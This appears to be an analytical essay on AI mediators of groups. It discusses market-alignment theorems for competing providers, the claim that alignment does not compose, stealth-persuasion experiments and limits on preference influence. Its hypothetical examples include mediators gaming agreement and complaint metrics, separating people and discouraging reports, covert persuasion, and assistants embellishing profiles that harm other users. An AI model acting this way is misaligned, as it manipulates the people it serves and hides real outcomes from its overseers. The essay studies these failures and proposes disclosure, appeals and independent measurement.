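Suppose Priya divides her devotion equally between her city and her temple, at 0.5 each, and has bought no weight of her own. A post about a transport compromise scores 0.8 in the city and 0.1 in the temple, and a post about a festival scores the reverse. If the city's weight is 2 and the temple's is 1, the transport post gets 0.85 and the festival post gets 0.50, so the transport post takes 63% of the attention Priya gives to the two. If the temple doubles its weight, the posts get equal attention. Unless Priya changes her devotion, her feed depends partly on how much weight the two organisations can afford to buy.

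Weyl and colleagues recognise that new or poor communities can't pay, but expect platforms to help them organise because these groups may become customers later. That gives platforms a good reason to help a cluster of start-ups, but a much weaker reason to help people who are likely to stay poor.

Deciding who belongs to a community is harder still. Software first has to detect the community from people's contacts, stated memberships and reactions to posts. The platform must then accept someone as the community's legitimate representative, and enough of the detected members must agree to join. A protest movement such as #MeToo has no obvious representative, while a cryptocurrency may have several. For a city or a country, the researchers consider the government's communications office the natural choice. That office would then pay to promote what citizens supposedly agree on. The software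 would determine what counts as agreement, but the office would choose how much weight to buy and which advertisements to accept. Members could vote a representative out, but only by passing a threshold set high enough to deter short-lived complaints.

A vote can't settle who belongs, because the result depends on who gets to vote. Suppose Dana and two others want Omar out of the book club, and two want him to stay. The vote is tied three to three if Omar takes part, but he loses three to two if he doesn't. A bridging score has the same problem, since it measures agreement only among the people the software counts as members.

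Members whose posts score well also gain standing, which they can spend to promote later posts, so early members may keep an advantage over newcomers. Weyl and colleagues argue for their design without proving that it works or testing it. They suggest starting small, for example with a feed that bridges the teams of a single employer.

### Providers compete

Competition might serve users well even if every provider has its own goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Suppose the doctor cares only about the quality of the treatment, while each of two companies cares about quality plus a bonus of 0.2 if she prescribes its drug. Whichever drug she picks, the average of the companies' utilities is quality plus 0.1. The average therefore ranks the drugs as she does, although neither company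 does.

The general condition, called market alignment, is that for every action *a* and every state of the world *y*,

| Σⱼ *wⱼ* *Uⱼ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε

Here *u* is the user's utility, *Uⱼ* is the utility of provider *j*, and *c* is a constant. The weights *wⱼ* are zero or more and add up to 1. In the example, both weights are 0.5, *c* is −0.1 and the error ε is 0.

Each provider first commits to a way of conversing, which corresponds to releasing a model. The user then learns how the models behave and makes the best use of them. The researchers study Nash equilibria, in which no provider can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

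Suppose the doctor did worse in an equilibrium than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant. Any company could switch to conversing as that assistant would. The proof assumes that she would then make the same choices whichever company switched, which is true if the conversation teaches her the best action. Apart from the constant, her utility is the average of the companies' utilities, so if she gains from the switch, at least one company gains too. That company would already have switched, so the equilibrium can't exist. When market alignment holds only approximately, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with the perfectly aligned assistant.

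This guarantee is much weaker when the providers share a bias. Suppose each company instead gains 0.2 from a prescription for either drug. The average of their utilities then also favours prescribing something. The smallest possible ε is 0.1, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.2, which is enough to cover every needless prescription the companies would want. Dating services share such a bias if they all earn more when users stay single.

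### Why personalisation matters

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues extend the model to many users. They use two conditions, both of which allow small errors and rule out negative weights.

- Weak market alignment: each provider's utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility is a weighted sum of the parts that concern that user.
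- Strong market alignment: each provider's utility is itself a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and every user counts for something with at least one provider.

If providers can treat each user differently, the weak condition guarantees that every user gets nearly as much, in every equilibrium, as a perfectly aligned provider could give them using the information that the providers share. If each provider must behave the same way toward everyone, the weak condition isn't enough to guarantee this.

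The researchers prove this with an example in which two users each want to learn a fact. In a simple version, provider 1 gets 1 point if the first user learns it and 2 points if the second user gives up. For provider 2, the users' roles are swapped. If both providers say nothing, both users give up and each provider gets 2 points. A provider that told everyone would get only 1, so both stay silent.

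With personalisation, provider 1 can tell the fact to the first user alone, hoping for 3 points, and provider 2 can do the same with the second user. Both users then learn the fact, and each provider gets 1 point. Competition leaves the providers worse off and the users better off, as in a price war.

Strong market alignment restores the guarantee without personalisation in some cases, such as when providers can reveal everything they know. The researchers tested how realistic the conditions are using survey answers, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of models matched the groups' views better than the best single model did. The errors were about 30% to 40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one. The models weren't competing in this test, and it measured typical errors, whereas the theorems depend on the largest error.

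### When one user's choice affects another

In both papers, a user's utility depends only on the state of the world and that user's own action after the conversation, though providers may care about what everyone does. This assumption about users fits a doctor choosing a drug, but it leaves out most of what a mediator does.

For example, suppose ten people have competing assistants write their dating profiles, and embellishing a profile gains its owner 2 points but takes 0.5 from each of the other nine. Whatever the others do, an assistant serves its user best by embellishing, and an assistant that refused would lose the user to a rival. When all ten embellish, each person gains 2 points and loses 4.5, so everyone is 2.5 points worse off than if all the profiles were honest, even though each assistant is perfectly loyal to its user.

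The proof for many users fails here because it assumes a provider can change how it treats one user without affecting the others. Personalisation can keep information separate, but it can't give Dana and Omar different guest lists for the same meeting. We could treat the book club as a single user, but we would then need to define a utility function for the club, so we would again have to choose among welfare functions.

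Großmann (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment "does not compose". Systems that are each aligned can form a group that isn't, so a guarantee for the members doesn't cover the group. An aligned group can also harm other groups, so the same question arises at each level.

As evidence, Großmann cites studies of groups of AI agents. In one, organisations of models trained to follow Claude's constitution met business goals better than single models did, but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, conformity could drive a population of agents toward the opposite of their default opinion. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. A defender of individual alignment could therefore attribute the results to flaws in those agents.

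That reply doesn't apply to the profile example, whose assistants are loyal by assumption, but the example relies on a narrow idea of loyalty. People often care about each other, and an assistant aligned with such a person would count the harm to others. When one user embellishes, the other nine lose 4.5 points in total. Anyone who gives other people's losses more than 44% of the weight they give their own gains would want an honest profile. If all ten users felt that way, aligning each assistant with its user would be enough.

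Concern for others doesn't prevent every failure, though. Suppose two flatmates each tell their own assistant to do whatever is best for both of them. Someone has to be home for the plumber, so each assistant cancels its user's plans to let the other go out, and both stay home. A single shared assistant would have cancelled only one person's plans. Dana may also sincerely believe that everyone, including Omar, is better off when he stays away. If Omar disagrees, assistants that faithfully serve each of them will still conflict.

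Aligning assistants with individual users can also align them with the group, as in Collina and colleagues' theorem for personalised assistants, but only when users don't affect each other or when their assistants share a goal and coordinate. A developer can't assume either condition holds for a mediator, so testing its replies to one user at a time won't show how it affects a group.

### Agreement without improvement

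An operator or a community could give the mediator a goal for the whole group, such as more agreement or fewer quarrels. But a mediator can meet that kind of goal without making anyone better off.

An AI mediator rewarded for agreement could produce it by changing what people want. Suppose six tenants disagree about whether to demand a new boiler. The mediator could spend a month telling the two angriest tenants that old boilers often last another winter. All six might then sign a letter that makes no demands, and the heating would still fail in January.

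The assistant can also raise the share of conversations that go well by keeping people apart. Suppose the book club consists of two cliques of three. Conversations go well 95% of the time within a clique and 60% of the time between cliques. Six of the 15 pairs are within a clique, so if every pair talks equally often, 74% of conversations go well. If the assistant invites the cliques on different evenings, the figure rises to 95%, even though no pair gets on any better and the other nine pairs no longer meet.

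A mediator scored on how few complaints users make can raise its score by making complaining tedious. Suppose members of a forum receive 40 insults a month and report half of them, so the operator counts 20. If the mediator starts answering every report with a long questionnaire, members might report only a tenth. The operator would then count 4, and would count only 6 even if the insults rose to 60. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

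### How far steering reaches

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view without saying that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

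On a three-question index of attitudes, the open conversation's effect was about ten times as large as the covert one. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.069. It didn't clearly grow over the weeks, and it didn't depend on how strong people's initial opinions were.

This is reassuring about a chatbot that occasionally slips an argument into a conversation. But if 1 point means that one person in a hundred changes sides, a service with 50 million users would change half a million minds. Open persuasion is also much more effective. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models persuaded participants more than standard campaign advertisements did.

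A mediator can also influence people without arguing, by choosing whom they meet and which messages they see. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which automated agents encouraged cooperation only between certain pairs of people in a network, and overall cooperation rose. Velez and colleagues' chatbot had no such control over its users' relationships. Omar's sense of whether the club wants him may also be easier to change than a view on economic policy, especially if he learns what the others think mainly through the assistant.

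### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose five constraints on that influence. A system shouldn't set people's short-term wants against their longer-term values, and people should endorse the changes when they look back. The system should limit how much and how quickly it changes their preferences, and shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

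The limit on how far and how fast the system may shift a person's preferences is measured against a baseline, such as no assistant. At each time *t*, Δ(*t*) is the distance between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and those they would have under the baseline. Every Δ(*t*) must stay within a cap, and their sum must stay within a total budget, *B*. Suppose Omar's wish to attend, on a scale from 0 to 10, would stay at 8 without the assistant but falls to 7.5, 7, 6.5 and 6 over four months with it. The distances are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5, so the assistant stays within a cap of 2 but exceeds a budget of 4.

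If the assistant has convinced Omar that he is bad company, he may look back and endorse his own exclusion, but the budget would still catch this case. However, nobody can observe what he would have wanted without the assistant, and perhaps Dana would have driven him away sooner. The budget also misses separation, because the assistant can invite the cliques on different evenings without changing what anyone wants.

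Kanwal and Tran leave the cap, the budget and the baseline open. They warn that a baseline of no intervention can protect harmful preferences, such as discriminatory ones. They also expect groups to be harder than single users, because members change each other's preferences. Their constraints are therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than as a safeguard developers could install today.

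### Disclosure, appeals and outside measurement

Disclosure is easier to put into practice. The book club's assistant could tell everyone that it tries to reduce quarrels and that it suggested separate evenings for that reason. Members could still be persuaded, since the aim was stated openly in the conversation that moved opinion by 21 points. Disclosure helps mainly by giving people something to object to, so it has to cover what the assistant withheld as well as what it showed them.

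People also need a way to object. LaCroix argues that affected communities should be able to contest decisions about AI systems or reshape them. For Omar, a useful right of appeal would start with a notice that the assistant had left him off the guest list. He would need a way to reply after losing access to the chat, and someone other than the assistant would need the power to put him back on the list. The operator also shouldn't penalize the assistant for appeals during training, because that would teach it to discourage them. Appeals work less well when a ranking slightly lowers the chances of a million people, because none of them can tell that it happened.

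Measuring outcomes outside the system can reveal harm that no individual would notice. An independent researcher could ask the tenants whether their heating works and the book club's members how many other members they still see. On the forum, the researcher could count insults in a random sample of posts rather than relying on reports.

A survey also has to include people who have left. If the club's six members rate it 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 2, the average is 6.3. If the person who gave it a 2 leaves, the average rises to 7.2, even though nobody is happier. As with feeds, researchers would need to randomise whole groups to isolate the mediator's effect.

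These measures stay informative only if developers don't train on them. Großmann cites research in which optimising a stand-in for the real goal first improved performance on the real goal and then reduced it. An operator that picks the survey questions can pick ones that make its product look good, so members should have a say in them. A debating society and a meditation group could reasonably judge an assistant that ends arguments quickly in opposite ways.
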